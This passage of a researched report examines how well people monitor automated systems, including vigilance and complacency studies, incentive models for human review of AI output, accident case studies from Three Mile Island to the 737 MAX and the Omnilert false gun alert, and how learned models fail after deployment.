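Casner and Schooler tested whether pilots' monitoring gets worse over time, as it does in laboratory studies, using 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full-motion simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each served as the monitoring pilot, who keeps watch while the other pilot flies, and had to make a standard callout as the aircraft approached each assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, and only one pilot made all nine. But they did no worse on the third callout of a flight segment than on the first. The segments averaged 16.5 minutes, which is long enough for the decline to appear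 in the laboratory but too short to represent hours of cruising.

### Attention to other tasks

The pilots probably avoided the decline because they seldom just watched. At 22 percent of the moments the researchers sampled, they were talking to someone or operating the aircraft's systems. But these interruptions also made them miss more callouts. Pilots made 82 percent of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42 percent (11 of 26) when they were busy with something else.

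About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36 percent of their answers were unrelated to the flight. When they could, the pilots seemed to save these thoughts for gaps in the work. During the approach, air traffic control left time between one altitude and the next, and 32 of the 38 off-task thoughts came in those gaps, where they did no visible harm. The earlier descent had no such gaps. There, pilots made 91 percent of the callouts due just before they reported an on-task thought, but only 68 percent of those due just before they reported an off-task one.

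Casner and Schooler could link 23 of the 35 missed callouts to another task, wandering thoughts or both, leaving 12 unexplained. These are associations in a small group. Altitude callouts are also a routine duty that pilots expect several times on every flight, and pilots have much less reason to look for an instrument fault that they may meet once in a career.

In *Mission Impossible?*, a UCSB news release about the study, Casner concludes that watching a computer work is a job for a robot. Software isn't prone to mind-wandering, but using it as the monitor again raises Bainbridge's question of who will notice when the software fails.

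### Rare faults

People also miss rare things when they are searching for them. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied naval operators who search sonar pictures of the seabed for threats and often find none in an entire set. According to the visual-search research that Smith and colleagues review, people stop searching sooner when targets are rare, which makes them more likely to miss the few there are.

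People should also demand stronger evidence of a fault when faults are rarer. By the formula for the best threshold, a fault present on one check in 10,000 requires evidence about 100 times as strong as a fault present on one check in 100, if each type of error does the same harm in both cases. An operator who adjusts to a reliable system this way will make fewer mistakes overall but dismiss more of the real faults.

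### Fatigue

Smith and colleagues tested how fatigue affects operators' search. They kept 36 trained military personnel awake for about 24 hours and gave them four sessions of a simulated search. In three sessions, including both overnight ones, an automated aid circled possible targets. The aid missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects.

The operators found about as many targets when tired as when rested. Their hit rate with the aid was 79 percent when rested, 81 percent in the session after midnight and 78 percent the next morning. When tired, they were no more likely to accept the aid's false cues, and they finished faster, averaging 73 minutes instead of 103.

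However, they became worse at judging their own reports. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while their confidence in correct detections stayed the same. The navy uses such ratings to help decide which resources to send to investigate an object. Trust in the aid also fell, from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although the aid had not changed. Repeated use, as well as tiredness, could have caused that fall.

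Nobody searched without the aid when tired, so the experiment can't show whether the aid protected performance. Smith and colleagues think expertise is a more likely reason that performance held up, because operators in one of the team's earlier studies had kept up their performance overnight without an aid. Each session had only five targets of the main type, and operators knew their task was to find targets. A tired operator who expects nothing to happen on a quiet night shift may do much worse.

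### Watching instead of controlling

A person who controls a process by hand can feel it respond, which might make a fault easier to detect. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a report for the American research organisation MITRE, reviews several decades of experiments on whether it does.

Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens had people either track a moving target on a screen by hand or watch an autopilot track it. Now and then, the system abruptly changed how it responded to control, and people pressed a trigger when they noticed. Those tracking by hand noticed sooner and more accurately. Removing the joystick's resistance did not make detection worse, although Kessel and Wickens had thought that the feel of the joystick was helping. In a later experiment, mental arithmetic impaired detection for people who were watching, while a second tracking task impaired it for people who were controlling.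 The two groups therefore seemed to use different mental resources to detect the same fault.

Ephrath and Curry (1977) found the opposite with 15 professional pilots, who landed a simulated aircraft with no view outside. Automation controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its vertical path, both or neither. Pilots took longer to detect failures in the directions they were controlling by hand, and they missed failures only in those directions.

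The tasks may explain the difference. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect faults if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Following a target on a screen meets both conditions, but landing blind in gusting wind may take up all of a pilot's attention. Gawron makes a similar distinction between simple and complex tasks. The explanation fits the results, but researchers proposed it after seeing them, and Gawron calls for more experiments.

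Operators can also become less involved even when their workload stays the same. In Casner and Schooler's study, both pilots had little to do but watch at the highest level of automation. Pilots reported off-task thoughts 21 percent of the time when they were officially the flying pilot and 41 percent when they were the monitoring pilot. Being responsible for the flight seems to have helped them stay focused on it.

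Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that attention shrinks when automation reduces the workload, so an underused operator has less of it available when something goes wrong. Another experiment in Gawron's review suggests that taking part in the diagnosis helps. Thirty maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support systems that gave the same advice. One required them to enter values from the affected equipment, and the other did everything automatically. Students with the fully automatic system took more wrong actions, and they were less systematic after the researchers removed the support.

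### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss faults. Forty people ran a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

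After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. But in a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. This fits the cockpit study, in which pilots missed more faults when they had something else to do.

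Gawron gives detection rates from a similar experiment that Parasuraman and others described in 1996. Participants again did the tracking and fuel management by hand. People who monitored the engines themselves detected 70 percent of malfunctions. When automation monitored the engines and failed, people detected less than 40 percent, and pilots less than 60 percent.

### When is rare checking a mistake?

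Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault does not prove that the operator was complacent. Checking takes time from other tasks, so a sensible operator will rarely check a reliable source and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. Researchers can call the operator complacent only if they know how often the operator should have checked.

A calculation for the tank shows what they mean. Suppose the operator compares the level gauge with the flow meters at regular intervals, and the comparison always exposes a faulty gauge. Frequent checks take more time, but rare ones leave a fault undetected for longer, by half an interval on average. The total cost is lowest when

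interval = √(2 × cost of a check ÷ (faults per hour × cost of an hour's undetected fault))

Suppose a check takes one minute, and an hour with an undetected fault is as bad as losing 50 minutes of the operator's time. The best interval between checks is then two hours if the gauge fails once in 100 hours on average, and 20 hours if it fails once in 10,000.

Now suppose an experimenter makes the gauge fail at a random moment and waits five hours. Every operator on the two-hour schedule will have found the fault, but only one in four on the 20-hour schedule will have. The reliable gauge would appear to cause complacency, even though both groups were checking exactly as often as they should.

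In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey agreed that judging complacency requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and argued that researchers can supply one. In AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation, the standard is the set of readings needed to verify each diagnosis, and students who accepted a wrong diagnosis without opening them all had checked too little. This approach works for tasks where the necessary evidence is a short list. It is harder to apply to continuous monitoring, because the right frequency of checking depends on fault rates and consequences that may be unknown.

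*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate a standard for dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best division was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike on the tank, so the standard depends heavily on what the modeller assumes. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people using automation of constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than others. But they improved over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse.

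### Displays with different reliability

In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested 96 people on three automated displays at once, which were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. People detected nearly the same share of failures on each display, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally. If reliability made people complacent, we would expect them to miss the largest share of failures on the most reliable display.

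Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people trust or distrust a set of displays as a whole. This is consistent with complacency if how much people check overall depends on how well the whole system works. Everyone in the experiment saw the same three displays, so the results can't show whether a more reliable set would have made people check less.

The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues does not contradict this result either. It compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and one of the constant groups had poor automation. People may have relaxed because the automation was predictable. But Gawron mentions another experiment in which people detected fewer failures as reliability rose, so the level of reliability probably matters in some settings.

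The least reliable display had six times as many errors as the most reliable one. By the reasoning used for the tank, the best checking rate rises with the square root of the error rate if all errors are equally serious, so people should have looked at the least reliable display about 2.4 times as often as the most reliable one. They looked at all three displays equally, which gave too much attention to the most reliable display and too little to the least reliable.

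The kind of failure mattered much more. People overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss leaves the display looking normal. Autopilot failures show a similar pattern. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, pilots failed to notice 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but five of 216 in which it slowly steered off course.

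### Shared responsibility

Organisations often assign a second person to watch a critical system. Skitka's student pairs did no better than students working alone, but that experiment could not show whether each partner had left the checking to the other. Cymek (2018) tested this directly in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, which some did alone and others shared with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only a team evaluation, while others expected feedback on their own performance.

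People who worked in pairs and expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. As a result, the two partners together found no more failures than one person would have. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than a single person.

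Suppose one person finds 80 percent of failures. Two people who each work as hard as the first and miss failures independently would find 96 percent between them. If each finds 25 percent fewer, their individual rates fall to 60 percent and their combined rate to 84 percent, which removes most of the benefit of the second person. If they also tend to miss the same failures, the remaining benefit disappears too.

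### The cost of motivating people to check

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that paying people to stay vigilant becomes more expensive for employers as a system improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends it to a wider range of payment schemes.

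In their model, an AI system's output is wrong with probability p. A worker reviews it with effort e, from 0 to 1, and catches a wrong output with probability q(e). The final report is then correct with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

The employer can't observe effort, so it pays the worker R dollars for each correct report. Extra effort earns the worker more only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p. In a simple model, a worker who makes effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches a fraction e of the AI's errors, and the effort costs the worker e² ÷ 2 dollars. The worker does best by choosing e = R × p, so the employer must pay 0.5 ÷ p dollars for each correct report to get half of full effort.

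| AI error rate | Payment per correct report |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5 |
| 1% | $50 |
| 0.1% | $500 |

The effort itself costs the worker only 12.5 cents each time. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate payment schemes have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy, although the payment may grow more slowly. According to Wharton, a rational manager might respond by delaying the better AI, dropping the human check, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

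The result holds only if payments can't be negative. A $500 fine for each missed error would produce the same effort at an error rate of 0.1 percent, and the worker would lose only 25 cents per report on average, but few people would accept a job on those terms. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors instead and paying a bonus for each one the worker catches. With errors in 5 percent of tasks and a $10 bonus, the worker in the simple model would again make half of full effort, however good the AI was, and the bonuses would cost 25 cents per task. The method works only if workers can't recognise the planted errors.

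The argument is mathematical and assumes that workers care only about money and effort. But a pilot has a strong personal reason to find a fault, and many nurses and engineers take pride in careful work. The argument therefore probably applies best to people who review large numbers of low-stakes outputs for a fixed rate.

### After a visible failure

People may check more carefully when they have just seen the system fail. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who used an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

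Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. Nearly everyone did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

| What the participant did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
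|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In five cases, they had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it, much like the AutoCAMS students who looked at the evidence but did not take it in. Participants were still confident in most tasks where a silent defect remained, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43.

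Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and some defects were much harder than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they describe it as suggestive. Seeing the agent fail gave participants no clear advantage overall, since they fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after it.

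## What happened in real cases when sensors or detectors were wrong?

Accident investigations show what working operators did when a sensor or detector was wrong and the consequences were serious. In the five cases below, there was evidence of the error, but the people who needed it sometimes could not see it and sometimes explained it away.

| Case | What the system reported | What contradicted it | Could the operators see it? |
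|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A relief valve had closed | A hot pipe and falling pressure | Yes, but the temperature display was behind the main panel |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Five missiles were on their way | The small number, and later the silence of the radars | Yes |
| Perpignan, 2008 | No sign of a stall | A third sensor and the low airspeed | Only the airspeed |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The aircraft was about to stall | The sensor on the other side | Only through its effects on other instruments |
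| Baltimore County, 2025 | A student might have a gun | The image, and a cancellation notice | Yes, but the principal missed the notice |

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light on the control panel went out, so the operators believed that the valve had closed.

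According to an account quoted in *Your lying virtual eyes*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about misleading displays, the light came on when power reached the solenoid, the electromagnet that operated the valve, and went off when the power stopped. It therefore showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position, although its label read "Light on – RC-RV2 open". The plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open during startup testing, but the light could not detect that fault because, once the power stopped, it would be dark whether the valve had closed or jammed open.

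A temperature sensor on the pipe below the valve gave better evidence, because escaping steam and water heat the pipe. Its display was behind a seven-foot instrument panel, and nobody had trained the operators to use it to check the valve. They did get readings of up to about 285°F (141°C) during the accident, but they had two other explanations for the heat. The valve had just opened, so the pipe would be hot for a while. The pipe had also been unusually warm for weeks, at around 200°F, because a valve was leaking slightly. Plant procedures required operators to close a backup valve at a much lower temperature than that, but they had not done so.

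Because of the slight leak, a warm pipe was weak evidence that the valve was open. But 285°F was well above the recent readings, and the longer the pipe stayed hot, the less plausible the other explanation became. A series of readings over time would have helped the operators more than a single reading.

They also misinterpreted a gauge that was probably correct. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, which normally means the system has plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were adding more. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water up towards the open valve. The pressure was falling while the coolant temperature stayed steady, which pointed to a leak. The operators had learned to keep the pressurizer level within limits, and they gave that reading priority over the pressure.

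The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the reactor's cooling water, escaped through the valve and another drainage route in the first 100 minutes. Part of the reactor core melted. Closing the backup valve or leaving the emergency pumps running would have kept the accident minor.

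The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures. It found that equipment failures helped prevent staff from recognising the plant's condition, and that deficient training left them unprepared. The control room made matters worse. One shift supervisor testified that it had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and maintenance tags covered some of the indicators. After the accident, the NRC required American plants to give operators a direct indication of whether a relief valve was open, based on its position or the flow through it.

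### The 1983 Soviet missile warning

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite system for detecting missile launches. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, so relations with the United States were very tense. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

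Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that investigators traced the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches. Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

The warning, its cause and Petrov's decision are fairly well established. His reasons are less certain, because the incident remained secret until the early 1990s and they come from interviews he gave years later. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

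These reasons were not equally strong. The small number of missiles mattered a great deal, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while nine in ten false alarms would show only a few. Seeing five missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by 90. This argument depended on a correct understanding of American plans and would have failed if the United States had chosen a small first strike.

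At first, the lack of radar detections was only weak evidence against an attack. A ground radar can detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon, minutes after launch, so the radars would have detected nothing at that point even in a real attack. The lack of detections became strong evidence only later, when missiles should have been visible. The second to fifth launch reports added little evidence of an attack, because they came from the same satellite as the first and the same reflection could explain them all.

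Petrov's judgement removed one reason for a Soviet launch, but nobody can know what would have happened if he had reported an attack. He could not launch missiles, and the decision to retaliate belonged to people much higher up, who might have waited for radar confirmation or doubted the warning themselves. Later accounts often call him the man who saved the world, though according to Russia Matters, people still debate how close such incidents came to war.

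A common safeguard is to require evidence from two kinds of sensor that use different physical principles, which American officers call dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines, while radars detect radio waves reflected from the missile. Russia Matters also mentions a false alarm in 1960, when an American early-warning radar falsely identified the rising moon as a Soviet missile. Each kind of sensor could have exposed the other's error, because the moon does not look like a rocket launch to an infrared satellite and sunlit clouds do not produce a missile's radar echo.

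If each kind of sensor gives a false warning on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years, and the errors are independent, both will give one on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. But the officers have to wait for the radars, and an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive.

The rule also fails if both kinds of data pass through a computer that is wrong. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system and produced a convincing picture of a Soviet attack. Officers ruled out an attack by checking directly with the satellite and radar sites.

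### Two frozen sensors at Perpignan

In the missile warning, the second kind of sensor was independent of the first. On an Airbus A320 that crashed off Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008, two of the three sensors of the same kind had failed in the same way. The crew were testing the aircraft's systems before it went back to its owner, Air New Zealand, at the end of a lease. All seven people on board died, and *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, lists them as two pilots and five passengers.

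The failed sensors measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320's computers normally prevent this by limiting how far the pilot can raise the nose.

AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, both sensors stopped moving while the aircraft was cruising at about 32,000 feet and stayed stuck until the end of the flight.

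The fault was hard to detect in cruise because the angle of attack changes little in steady flight, so a frozen sensor still gives plausible readings. When the aircraft slowed down and the angle increased, only the third sensor followed the change. The computers compared all three sensors and rejected the working one because the other two agreed.

The crew then tested the protection that depended on these sensors. They had shortened the flight because air traffic control could not accommodate the full test programme, and they decided to do the low-speed check during the approach. BEA's final report, quoted on the pilots' forum PPRuNe (2010), describes the check as unprepared and puts it at about 4,000 feet. The pilots slowed the aircraft and waited for the computers to stop the nose from rising. The computers did not intervene because two sensors were frozen at a safe angle.

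The pilots did not normally see the sensor readings, but they could see their airspeed. Their test document listed the minimum speeds at which the protection should act, and the BEA found that they had not called out those speeds. Comparing their airspeed with the list would have shown that the protection was late and the test should stop. Because they had not agreed on a limit in advance, they could easily keep waiting for the computers to respond.

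A stall warning eventually sounded, apparently because the third sensor was still working. By then the automatic trim had moved the tail's stabilizer to a fully nose-up position. When the crew added power to recover, the nose rose steeply, and they lost control.

AIN attributes the accident mainly to the crew's improvisation, and says the resulting workload kept them from noticing the jammed sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that the crew had little training or experience in check flights. Both points are fair, but even a properly prepared crew would have been flying an aircraft that had stopped using its only good sensor. The test document gave the crew a way to find the fault without knowing anything about the sensors. The European Union adopted specific rules for maintenance check flights in 2019.

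### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a new flight-control function called MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor showed the angle as too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, and it could do this repeatedly.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. Surfing Complexity quotes both investigation reports. The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that was miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody detected the error at the time. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor began giving wrong readings shortly after takeoff.

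The faulty sensor set off several warnings at once. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. The aircraft's computers also used the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's readings no longer matched the first officer's, and the aircraft warned of those disagreements too. Meanwhile, MCAS kept pushing the nose down. All of these problems had one cause, so they did not corroborate one another as independent signs would, but a crew could easily take them for separate problems.

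The best evidence against the stall warning was the reading from the other sensor. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's reading rose to about 75 degrees while the right sensor's stayed near 15. An airliner climbing away from a runway cannot have an angle of attack of 75 degrees, so the two readings and basic physics were enough to identify the bad sensor. But the pilots could not see either reading. Boeing had intended every MAX to show a message when the sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which neither aircraft had.

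Another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before the first crash. The captain compared both pilots' instruments with a third, standby set and concluded that the left side was wrong. Comparing only the two pilots' instruments would not have shown which side was wrong. The nose kept dropping, so the crew switched off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer, which also stopped MCAS, and flew on to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit also helped.

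But the captain's maintenance entry did not mention the shaking column or that the crew had turned off the stabilizer motor. The engineers who worked on the aircraft that night did not find the bad sensor. The next crew took off without knowing how the previous one had regained control, and had to work it out with less time and no third pilot.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. Before allowing it to fly again in the United States in late 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed. The system does not need to identify which sensor is wrong, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Boeing also had to limit MCAS to one activation for each high-angle event and make the disagreement message work on every aircraft.

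### The Baltimore County gun alert

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, people recognized a false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still handcuffed students. The alert came from Omnilert, software the district uses to search security-camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old who had been eating a bag of Doritos and was waiting outside with friends after football practice.

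Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

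Investigators for the state's Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified object near the hip. Their report, which The Baltimore Banner quotes at length, differs from the many news reports that describe the software as mistaking a crisp packet for a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. The district's timeline records that the reviewers cancelled the alert, but not whether they recognised the packet.

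Under the district's procedure, its safety staff decided whether to confirm or cancel an alert. They would call the police if they confirmed it, and nobody was to take further action if they cancelled it. But 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Principals received alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed, though nothing prevented them from acting on an alert.

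The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, and the inspector general noted that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss it. The principal reported noticing it only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The cancellation was issued 11 minutes before the principal contacted the school's officer and 17 minutes before the first police car arrived.

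The report also lost information as people passed it on. The safety staff had an image and a decision that it needed no response, but the principal had only the image. The officers driving to the school had a report of an armed person, which gave them much less reason for doubt. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

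The student's family suspected that race had influenced the alert. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, reasoning that the software responds to objects and does not consider race. But software can have unequal error rates without using race as an input, so testing whether false alerts occur more often for Black students would provide stronger evidence. The student's grandfather also raised the possibility of human bias, asking whether the principal would have called the police about white teenagers.

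Four current and former students sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are the company Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The students seek damages and an order barring the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The court has not yet tested their claims. Omnilert told the Banner that it was reviewing the lawsuit and was sorry for the students' fear.

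The complaint also alleges that Omnilert's human reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it without noticing the mistake, and that the software had given 90 percent confidence that the object was a gun, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

That figure is hard to reconcile with the district's experience. The inspector general found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If 1 percent of alerts are true, raising the probability to 90 percent requires evidence that appears about 900 times as often in true alerts as in false ones. A blurred object in a student's hand is much weaker evidence than that. The comparison is rough, because some alerts may have shown a real gun that needed no police response, such as one carried by an officer. Even so, anyone who read "90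 percent" as the chance of a gun would have greatly overestimated it.

The district retrained its administrators in November 2025 and agreed to adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The students' lawyers want further changes, recommending that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert.

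Another option would be to send principals only the alerts that safety staff have confirmed. At Kenwood, that would have kept the alert from reaching the principal. In a real shooting, it would delay the principal's warning by a minute or two, and people could die as a result. The district could avoid that delay by still sending every alert immediately but making the cancellation replace the original image, so that nobody could open a cancelled alert without seeing that it had been cancelled.

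WTVF reports that a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the attacker's handgun. Raising the software's threshold might have prevented the false alert at Kenwood, but it would make missed guns more likely.

### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often people detect faulty signals from sensors and alarms. Suppose that operators receive 10,000 faulty signals and catch 99 percent of them. They miss 100, and ten of those lead to accidents. Investigators study those ten cases, and because an operator missed the fault in every one, a reader of their reports could conclude that operators nearly always miss faults, when they actually miss 1 in 100.

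These cases suggest that successes are missing from the record. Baltimore County's staff had dealt with thousands of alerts, but only the one that ended with drawn guns led to a state investigation and a lawsuit. The Lion Air crew who identified the faulty instruments appear in an accident report only because the aircraft crashed the next day. Petrov's success is famous because the stakes were so high, and even that stayed secret for years.

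Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important evidence look more obvious than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. At Three Mile Island, the pipe temperature was one reading among hundreds, and the operators did not know it was important. Hindsight can also make people's judgment look better. Petrov's reasoning seems wise because no missiles came, but the same reasoning would seem reckless if the United States had launched a small first strike.

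Accident reports are still good evidence of how a failure can happen. The frozen sensors at Perpignan show that two out of three sensors can agree and be wrong, though not how often this happens. To learn how often operators succeed, researchers also need records of ordinary faults and near misses.

Such records can also prevent accidents if they reach the right people. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators also misread the rising pressurizer level and cut back the emergency pumps, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed off the leak. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake with worse results. The company had not passed that warning on to Three Mile Island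 by the time the valve there stuck open 18 months later.

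## Can people tell when an AI-driven monitor is wrong?

The laws of physics were enough to show that the sensor reading on the 737 MAX was wrong, and the tank's operator can calculate what the level should be and compare it with the gauge. No physical law links the pixels of a security-camera image to the alert "gun". The software that produces such an alert is usually a learned model, a program whose developers adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples. To check a learned model's output, a person usually has to look at the same image or listen to the same recording and judge it themselves.

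### How learned models fail

Learned models often make more errors in conditions that their training examples did not cover. Researchers have found this with software that checks heart recordings for murmurs, which are extra sounds from turbulent blood flow that can indicate disease. In *AudioFuse* (2025), researchers trained three models on one collection of recordings, retrained only the final layers, and then tested the models on another collection from different surroundings. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked an abnormal recording above a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model that used pictures of the sound's frequencies scored 0.49, one that used the raw sound wave scored 0.68, and a combination of the two scored 0.72.

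An AI-driven monitor's output may look much the same when it is wrong as when it is right. *StethoLM* (2026) reports on a model that gives written answers to questions about heart and lung sounds. Its accuracy fell from 47.8 to 25.2 percent on recordings from other devices, settings and groups of patients. A measure of how closely its wording resembled the correct answers fell much less, from 71.8 to 64.8 percent. The answers still sounded like clinical language, so a reader would have had little warning that accuracy had fallen by about half.

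Such failures are not inevitable. *Congenital Heart Disease Classification Using Phonocardiograms* (2025) reports that a model trained in Bangladesh to detect congenital heart disease detected murmurs with 92 percent accuracy in another population recorded with different devices. It did less well on another dataset that the researchers used only for testing. It is hard to predict which new conditions will cause failures.

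A model's final report can also leave out signs that the model is failing. Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, added artificial noise to recordings from 942 patients and ran two murmur detectors on them. One stayed between 68 and 79 percent accurate, but the other fell to 23 percent when short clicks corrupted a tenth of the signal. The second detector divides each recording into short windows, classifies each one, and reports a murmur if the windows classified as having one total at least three seconds. Noise made the classifications inconsistent from window to window, which could have warned an operator, but the final report gives only the overall result for the patient.

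The choice of score can also hide a failure. Ladislaus and colleagues used a standard score that gives a correctly identified murmur five times the weight of a correctly identified healthy heart. In their data, a detector that reported a murmur in every patient would be right for only 19 percent of them but would score about 50 percent.

Performance can also drift after a hospital installs a model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists changes in patients, medical practice, equipment and diseases among the causes. This can happen even when every sensor is working and nobody has changed the model. For example, *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examines what happens to breast cancer models when a manufacturer updates the ultrasound software that supplies their images. Only some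 of the models still performed well after the update.

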